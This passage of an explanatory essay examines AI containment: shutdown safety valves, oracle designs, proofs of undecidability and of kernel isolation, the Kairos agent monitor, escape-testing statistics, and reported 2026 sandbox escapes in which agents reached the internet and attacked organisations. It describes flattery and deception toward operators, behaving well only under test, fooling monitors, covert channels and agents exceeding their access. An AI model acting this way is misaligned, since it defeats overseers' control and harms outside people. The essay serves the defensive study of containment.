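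There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. A program can reuse memory, so it might first work out what happens in the room and then use the same space to simulate the archive. If the penalty counts only the most memory used at any one time, the second explanation may incur no extra penalty. A crude simulation of the outside world could also need less memory than an accurate simulation of the operator's brain. If the two explanations need the same amount of memory, even a more severe penalty on memory can't separate them. A severe penalty also disfavors detailed explanations that are true, so the AI may take much longer to become useful.

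The theorem also puts no limit on how long the AI may take to settle on a safe explanation. An AI that still misunderstands its rewards may be too ignorant to do much damage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The algorithm is an idealisation that considers far more explanations than any real computer could handle, and ordinary neural networks don't choose among explanations by weighing their memory use.

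Even if the theorem applies, it covers only the AI's incentives outside the room. Inside, the AI still has an incentive to get a high reward from the operator, by flattery or deception if that works better than honest effort. It might design a battery that impresses the operator and catches fire five years later. The AI would have no reason to cause the fire or to prevent it, since nothing that happens after the door opens affects its reward.

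### The shutdown safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests giving the AI the goal of being switched off, which a successful escape would satisfy harmlessly. Conitzer credits earlier work on the idea, especially by Goldstein and Robinson. Most goals give an AI a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve them once it is off. An AI whose main goal is to be off has the opposite incentive. It also has a secondary goal, such as answering questions, which it pursues while it can't reach the switch.

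The design puts a deliberately weak box inside one that is as strong as possible, with a simple, reliable off switch between them. The AI starts in the inner box. An AI of modest ability can't get out, so it continues its work. An AI that has become dangerously capable breaks through the inner wall, reaches the switch and turns itself off.

The builders must make sure that every dangerous ability also lets the AI open the inner box. If they worry about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the internet, they can set up a public web page and tell the AI that a single visit will cause a shutdown. An AI that gained access, or could talk a person into visiting the page, would achieve its goal at once. If they worry about manipulation, they can offer puzzles about what people think and feel, with release from the inner box as the prize. These puzzles must be easier than manipulating the staff.

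Conitzer sets out an informal proof that such a scheme would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI. It requires four things to be true for every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level of ability is enough to leave the inner box.
2. People will test an AI between these two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately leave the inner box and press the switch.
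4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and presents the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. The builders might overlook a dangerous ability, or an AI's abilities might jump past the safe range between two tests. The last assumption may be the least realistic in a competitive industry. A company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner wall until the shutdowns stop, which defeats the purpose of the valve.

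The goal of being switched off can also go wrong. The AI might delay shutting down to make sure nobody ever turns it back on, or create other AIs to guard the switch. It might even shut itself down by destroying everything around it. Conitzer would therefore specify that the AI press this particular switch, quickly and without side effects, but nobody knows how to define "without side effects" precisely. Work on low-impact AI would help here.

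Copies are a problem for this design, as they are for the counterfactual oracle. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should consider what its decision implies about similar agents. An AI following such a theory might help other AIs shut down before pressing its own switch, because helping them is evidence that they would help it. Conitzer suggests defining the goal as shutting down without help from other AIs, and thinks this might be enough.

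The AI might also waste its time looking for the switch. If shutdown took absolute priority, even a tiny chance of reaching it would be worth more than any amount of useful work. The builders therefore need to give the two goals comparable values. Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 points and an hour of useful work is worth one. The AI should then keep working if an hour of searching has less than a 0.1% chance of success. Alternatively, the builders can promise to switch the AI off after it does a good job, so that work becomes its best route to shutdown.

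A working valve could itself be very damaging if the AI reaches the switch after years of use, because the economy would suddenly lose a system it had come to depend on. Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never, so that a shutdown is more likely to come early.

### Whether training produces the intended incentive

All of these designs specify an incentive, but specifying a reward doesn't guarantee that the trained AI will pursue that reward and nothing else. Conitzer warns that training might produce an AI that appears to have the right goal whenever people evaluate it but behaves differently elsewhere. If an AI has also learned to finish every task it is given, it may postpone its shutdown until it has completed the secondary task, perhaps by making large changes in the world.

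*Underspecification of Oracle AI* reaches a similar conclusion about forecasting. It argues that the safest oracle would ignore the consequences of its own predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and nobody currently knows how to structure training to make one more likely. According to the post, counterfactual oracles are potentially much safer than ordinary ones, but only to the extent that training really makes them ignore consequences. It also argues that the versions people have some idea how to build are less safe than certain versions that nobody knows how to build.

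Builders can't tell from historical data which kind of oracle they have. Suppose they train two oracles on the records of 10,000 banks. One always reports the probability it believes, and the other reports whatever it expects to score best. Their forecasts come too late to affect those banks, so the two oracles give the same answers and get the same scores. They differ only when depositors read their forecasts.

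Some designs are meant to avoid rewarding consequences. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a counterfactual oracle doesn't need a reward to pursue and could be a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence. According to Heitzig, the Scientist AI programme of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues separates a predictor from the system that decides which predictions to release, and blocks any learning signal from the released predictions back to the predictor. This prevents the predictor from being trained directly in how to steer people. But Hudson's third route remains possible, because an AI that has learned to predict well from old data may generalise badly to a world in which people read its answers.

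Builders can partly check a counterfactual oracle while it is in use, because the withheld answers are a random sample of all its answers. If the oracle often distorted its forecasts to influence readers, it would score worse on the withheld ones, and its builders could notice. A single distorted forecast is much harder to catch. At an erasure rate of 1%, it has a 99% chance of reaching readers unscored, and even if the device withholds it, one wrong forecast looks much like an ordinary error.

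## Checking the evidence: proofs, tests and the record

People who claim that a box is safe, or that no box can be, may support the claim with a mathematical proof, test results or the record of similar boxes. All three depend on assumptions, so even a sound proof or an honest test can mislead someone who doesn't know what those assumptions are.

### The claimed proof that containment is impossible

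In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, even in principle. They published the argument in a journal in 2021 under the same title. The title of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim than the theorem they proved.

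Their proof starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, somebody could use it to write a contrary program that reads the code of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. The contrary program would then run forever if the other program would stop, and stop if the other would run forever. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible.

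Alfonseca and colleagues then showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, and then carries out a fixed harmful action.
3. The new program does harm if T stops on I, and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. A perfect test for harm, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T stops.
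5. No program can reveal this for every T and I, so nobody can build a perfect test for harm.

The third step works only if T does no harm while running. Alfonseca and colleagues justified this on the grounds that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof, "is isolated from the external world". The proof thus assumes that an isolated computation is harmless, which is what the builders of a box hope to achieve.

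The theorem also depends on an unusual definition of containment. An AI counts as "containable" only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. Burying the computer in concrete fails this definition because the AI could never act. Alfonseca and colleagues discussed complete isolation separately, and objected that people would lose the enormous benefits of the AI. Their theorem is therefore about deciding when an AI may safely act, and does not show that an AI can escape complete isolation.

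### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out one program that judges every possible program correctly, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone who reads its code can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program.

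Alfonseca and colleagues gave a harder example, the *busy beaver*, which is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before stopping. No general method can identify all busy beavers. In 2016, people still believed, but had not proved, that about 40 programs with only five states, or internal settings, would run forever. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This is good evidence that people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but these programs took decades of work and were tiny compared with any AI.

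The theorem also permits a test that rejects every program it cannot confirm is harmless. Such a test can always finish and never approve a harmful program, as long as it sometimes rejects a harmless one. For example, it could approve only programs that add up a list of numbers and print the total. It would reject nearly all useful software, which limits its usefulness but does not endanger anyone.

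A time limit removes the difficulty in the proof. If the box stops every program after a million steps, people can run a copy on an isolated machine for that many steps, with the same input, and see whether it reaches the harmful instruction. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) proposed a related constraint, that an AI must always reach an end state after a finite number of steps. They argued that people should build safety into an AI from the start, because nobody can reliably check an arbitrary model for it afterwards.

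Finally, a barrier may not need to predict anything. The water company's filter can't print 9, no matter how unpredictable the AI behind it is, so the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to the filter.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that its input is the state of the world. They accepted that *formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but thought the restrictions would make an AI useless against epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program step by step, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to work through.

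CSER's answer is logically right, but it matters less for a box than for an AI at large, because a filter can stay simple however general the AI behind it is. CSER also acknowledged that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice. For example, an AI that always stops within an hour can still write a page of advice, and no theorem about halting helps a reader predict what will happen if they follow it.

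The dispute continues, partly because the argument is easy to apply to other properties. CSER traced the argument to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that for any property of what programs compute, if some programs have it and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same theorem against attempts to verify an AI's goals. Whenever someone cites the theorem against a safety measure, the question is whether that measure needs to judge every possible program.

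### What the proof about seL4 covers

Positive proofs need equally careful reading. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues published one of the strongest, a proof that seL4, a small operating-system *kernel*, enforces a version of noninterference. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the computer's memory and keeps programs apart. The computer-checked proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that people actually run.

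Suppose an AI and an email program share a computer, and the engineers configure seL4 to let nothing pass from the AI to the email program. The AI can write to its own memory and make any request of the kernel, but by the theorem it can't change what the email program can read. The proof covers those 8,830 lines of code themselves, so a programming mistake in them can't invalidate this result.

Murray and colleagues assumed the correctness of the hardware, the compiler that turns C into machine instructions, a small amount of low-level code, and the code that starts the computer. They also assumed that no device could change the computer's memory without going through the kernel. The engineers must also configure the kernel correctly, since it will enforce even a configuration that lets the AI send email.

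The proof leaves out timing. Programs on one computer often share a *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. If the AI fills the cache, the email program has to fetch its data from slower memory. The email program still reads the same data, so the theorem holds, but a program that measures the delay can receive a message from the AI.

Later work has addressed some of these gaps. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein showed that seL4's machine instructions match its C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues added *time protection*, which gives each program its own share of the cache, clears other leftover traces when the computer switches between programs, and makes every switch take a fixed time. The protection is incomplete on some processors, which offer no way to clear every trace. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues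 gave a computer-checked proof that time protection works in a general model of an operating system, a step towards a proof for seL4's own code.

The assumption about hardware has turned out to matter. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in a large share of the world's processors that let programs infer data they were not allowed to read. A proof about a kernel's code can remain valid while the processor running that code leaks secrets.

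A kernel like seL4 can isolate a boxed AI very well from other software on the same machine. Its proof does not cover the answers that the builders deliberately let through, or the person who reads them.

### The case for provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to a controllable AI of human ability or better. Under their plan, people would train an AI, use other AI tools to extract what it had learned, and rewrite this as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets a specification. Special hardware would run only code that had a valid proof.

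The undecidability theorem doesn't rule out this plan, because the hardware doesn't have to determine whether each program is harmless. It rejects any program without a proof, including many harmless ones. The plan also relies on proofs being easy to check, whoever found them. The original proof that seL4's code does what its designers specified took about 20 person-years, so people could verify far more software if AI found such proofs quickly.

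Critics doubt that formal verification can extend from software to the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most are too complicated for the models on which proofs depend. Suppose engineers prove that a controller never opens a valve while the pressure is above a limit. The proof assumes that the pressure sensor is accurate and the valve isn't stuck, and proving more about the code can't establish either.

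Extracting the algorithm is also a serious obstacle. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, researchers could recover a complete algorithm from a neural network only in very small or specialised cases. Engineers also still have to write the specification, and nobody knows how to specify harmless advice.

The case for proof is much stronger for the parts of a box than for the effects of a boxed AI's advice. Engineers can define exactly what a filter, a proof checker or a small kernel should do, and its code is short enough to verify, even though the AI inside may still be poorly understood.

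### How to read a guarantee: the example of Kairos

A system published in October 2026 shows how a guarantee can be real but narrow. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for AI agents, designed mainly to stop attackers from taking control of an agent through text it reads. The agent runs in a *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a complete computer. When it tries to change a file or contact a website, the monitor can release the action, refuse it or hold it. While an action is on hold, the agent keeps working as if the action had succeeded, so a person or a second AI can see what the agent does next before deciding.

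Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside ever sees one that the monitor refused. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, but they depend on three assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The monitored channels are the only ones to the outside | Somebody leaves another connection open |
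| The company that runs the AI model isn't working with the attacker, so the monitor can let the agent's traffic with it pass | An attacker receives data through that company's services without its knowledge |
| The host computer and the monitor work correctly | A flaw lets the agent tamper with the monitor |

Most claims about boxes depend on the first assumption, which the guarantee can't establish. If an engineer forgets a wireless card, every statement about the monitored channels may still be true, but the agent can use the card.

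Hempel and colleagues also say they do not consider escape from the virtual machine, covert channels, attacks that stop the system from working, or harm that the agent's response text causes on its own. Leaving out the response text may be reasonable for a coding agent, but an oracle affects the world mainly through that text.

Even within its limits, the guarantee covers only *confinement*, meaning that effects have to pass through the monitor. It doesn't cover *authorisation*, meaning that the monitor releases only the right effects. Hempel and colleagues measured authorisation instead. In 629 simulated attacks on an agent built on GPT-4.1, the attacker's success rate fell from 47.0% without a defence to 2.7% (about 17 successes) with Kairos. The rate was 8.8% in another benchmark, which used a weaker model and an attacker that rewrote its text after each failure.

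These figures don't show whether an agent could escape the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulated the agent's tools in the computer's memory and there was no real boundary to break. For authorisation, Hempel and colleagues also assumed that the agent would not deliberately disguise where its data came from. An AI trying to deceive the monitor might do so, and then only the confinement guarantee would apply.

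In the same measurements, a cautious monitor made the agent much less useful. The agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks when the monitor refused everything that its written policy did not clearly permit, compared with 85.1% when a second AI decided the doubtful cases. The second AI made no measurable difference to security in these tests, but an attacker could try to persuade it, because it reads text that the attacker may have written.

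### What a test without an escape shows

Tests can cover things nobody has managed to model, such as a forgotten connection. Suppose testers run an AI in a box 300 times and it never escapes. If the true rate of escape were 1% per run, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

If a box gets through 300 test runs without an escape, testers can be about 95% confident that its escape rate is below 1%. That is a weak guarantee for a box in daily use, because a rate just under 1% would produce nearly 100 escapes in 10,000 sessions. A box that fails once in 200 runs on average would still pass the test 22% of the time. The upper limit on the escape rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

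The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers use only ten different tasks and repeat each one 30 times, and the outcome depends entirely on the task, they have in effect made ten observations. The 95% limit then rises from 1% to about 26%. Agents that can communicate also break the assumption, because one that finds a way out may tell the others. Testing 300 agents separately therefore provides little information about 300 agents that share a message board.

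A test result applies only to the model and conditions tested. A new model may find a flaw that the old one missed, and a change to the network may create one. The result also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that attackers who hid instructions in text that Claude Opus 4.7 was reading succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt. A tester who reported only the first figure would be accurate but would understate the risk from a determined attacker.

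If an AI can recognise a test, the test conditions may differ from those of real use without the testers knowing. Anthropic reported that Claude models have spontaneously identified the benchmark they were running on. If an AI behaves well only when it detects a test, three million clean test runs are no better than 300 as evidence of how it will behave in real use.

The result of testing a box depends partly on who is trying to break it. Anthropic reported that "auto mode" in its coding agent, Claude Code, which automatically reviews the agent's actions, catches about 83% of overeager behaviour, in which the agent does more than its user wanted, before it happens. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claimed that it got past auto mode 80% of the time. Both figures may be right, since only the second concerns a deliberate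 attack. Someone judging whether a box would hold a hostile AI should therefore give more weight to tests by people who were trying to defeat it.

A single escape is much easier to interpret than a clean record, because it is enough to refute the claim that escape is impossible.

### The containment failures of 2026

The failures of 2026 refuted several such claims. OpenAI assumed that agents in its training and testing sandboxes could use their one permitted route out only to fetch software, but they reached the open internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic assumed that its security tests had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a partner, and Claude compromised the systems of real organisations. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that Google's Gemini attacked some websites, but he says Google coaxed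 it into doing so, which makes this weaker evidence of a failed barrier.

Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) also cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that agents in its own tests of the two companies' models had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. All these tests were supposed to measure dangerous abilities safely.

Testers could easily miss such a failure. Willison reported in July that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. If most of the runs never had a connection to the outside, the rate among those that did could have been far higher.

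In the OpenAI case, one of the company's teams saw an agent posting to a shared message board in late May but did nothing, according to Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. The security team acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a service. An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it, so a judge should ask what the staff did the last time one went off.

Green also noted that the agents, though isolated in separate sandboxes, changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions through a service they all used. He argued that personal agents connected by email and shared documents would have everything they need to spread harmful instructions from one to the next, like a computer worm. OpenAI has released evidence that models will pass on such instructions, but Green hadn't seen it happen outside tests. He thought the known incidents might be only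 a small fraction of the total.

People who accept these facts still disagree about what caused the incidents. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, argues that badly built sandboxes are easy to escape and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. The security expert Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believed that even a freely available model from 2025 could have done something similar, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Many AI safety researchers instead see the incidents mainly as evidence that the agents had the wrong goals.

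AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a middle position. It agrees that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but says that securing agents is not a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as the agents do. This seems the most reasonable reading. A better sandbox might well have held in July, but we can't tell from the incident how well it would hold against next year's models.

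Outsiders must make these judgements largely from what the companies published. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that the companies' explanations were plausible, but that the public could not fully verify them or know whether anything was missing. He understood why a company might not want to describe its sandbox in detail, but pointed out that security usually improves when more people can look for flaws.

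Coder's chief executive complained that almost no standard lets buyers compare sandboxes, and recommended a draft scheme from March 2026. The scheme scores each layer of protection from 0 to 4. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces it, and 1 if it works only as long as the program inside cooperates. It scores 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could change it, 3 if the operating system's kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is part of the system's structure. Even without the full scheme, a judge can ask which of these descriptions fits each closed channel. For example, "no internet access" would score 0 if it were only a sentence in the AI's instructions.

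### Limiting the damage

Companies that sell agents can't disconnect them, so they try to make failures less likely and less harmful. Anthropic, which treats likelihood and damage as separate parts of the risk, says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and people give them more access. Containment is meant to cap the damage.

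Suppose an agent does something destructive in one session out of 1,000. The average loss per session is $1 if the agent can reach only a folder whose loss would cost $1,000, but $10,000 if it can reach a system whose loss would cost $10 million. Making the agent ten times more reliable would reduce the larger figure to $1,000, which is still 1,000 times the average loss from the less reliable agent confined to the folder.

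Anthropic first relied on users to approve what Claude Code did, but users approved about 93% of its requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. The company then added a sandbox that let the agent work freely within certain limits, which reduced the number of requests by 84%. It also keeps some things entirely out of the agent's reach. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, whether by mistake, because of an attacker or on purpose. This guarantee is much firmer than a claim that the agent is unlikely to misuse a password it has.

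Anthropic's own record includes two cases in which such limits failed. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee unknowingly gave Claude malicious instructions, and Claude leaked secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The failed assumption was that a user's instructions reflect what the user wants. In the other case, user data left through a service the agent was allowed to contact, because the designers had assumed that an approved destination would be used only for approved purposes. Anthropic concluded that every function available at an approved address is a potential way out.

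That second case is also relevant to Kairos. The data left through the services of the company that ran the model, although the company wasn't working with the attacker. A judge who reads that a system trusts its model provider should ask what else the agent, or someone using it, could do with the provider's services.

Anthropic found that the parts it had built itself were the weakest, while standard isolation software had been dependable. That evidence was fair in May, but it came mostly from years of attacks by people. In September, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber defeated a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. A long record against human attackers may be weak evidence of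 how the same software will perform against AI.

Strong isolation can also hide what the agent is doing. Business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that confined Anthropic's Cowork agent. The company lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What the failures imply about an isolated box

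The sandboxes that failed in 2026 were connected to something outside, sometimes by design and sometimes by mistake. Their failures don't show how often an AI would escape from a computer with no network connection, no shared equipment and no devices to control. An agent that finds a flaw in a network filter has shown great skill at using a connection, but that skill is of no direct use without one.

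The failures weaken the claim that a particular box is isolated. Anthropic believed that its tests had no internet access, and told Claude so. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes but could still influence each other. People who describe a box as sealed may also sincerely believe it and be wrong. Before the AI runs, someone should therefore inspect the cables, remove the wireless hardware and try to contact the outside from inside the box. Anthropic could have found its mistake without running any AI, by loading a web page from inside the test environment.

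The inspection should continue after the AI starts, because a box can lose its isolation gradually. Engineers may install an update, attach a shared disk or add a remote connection to avoid a trip to the building. Each change can be harmless on its own and still make the original inspection out of date.

Even if a box is isolated, someone still reads the answers that people use. The agents of 2026 mostly attacked computers, so their record is poor evidence of how well an AI could persuade a careful gatekeeper. It is better evidence of the risk from answers that contain software. If engineers copy a program out of the box and run it on a connected machine, the AI's hacking skills may become useful again even though the AI never left the box. The engineers would have to check that program as thoroughly as they checked the box's walls.
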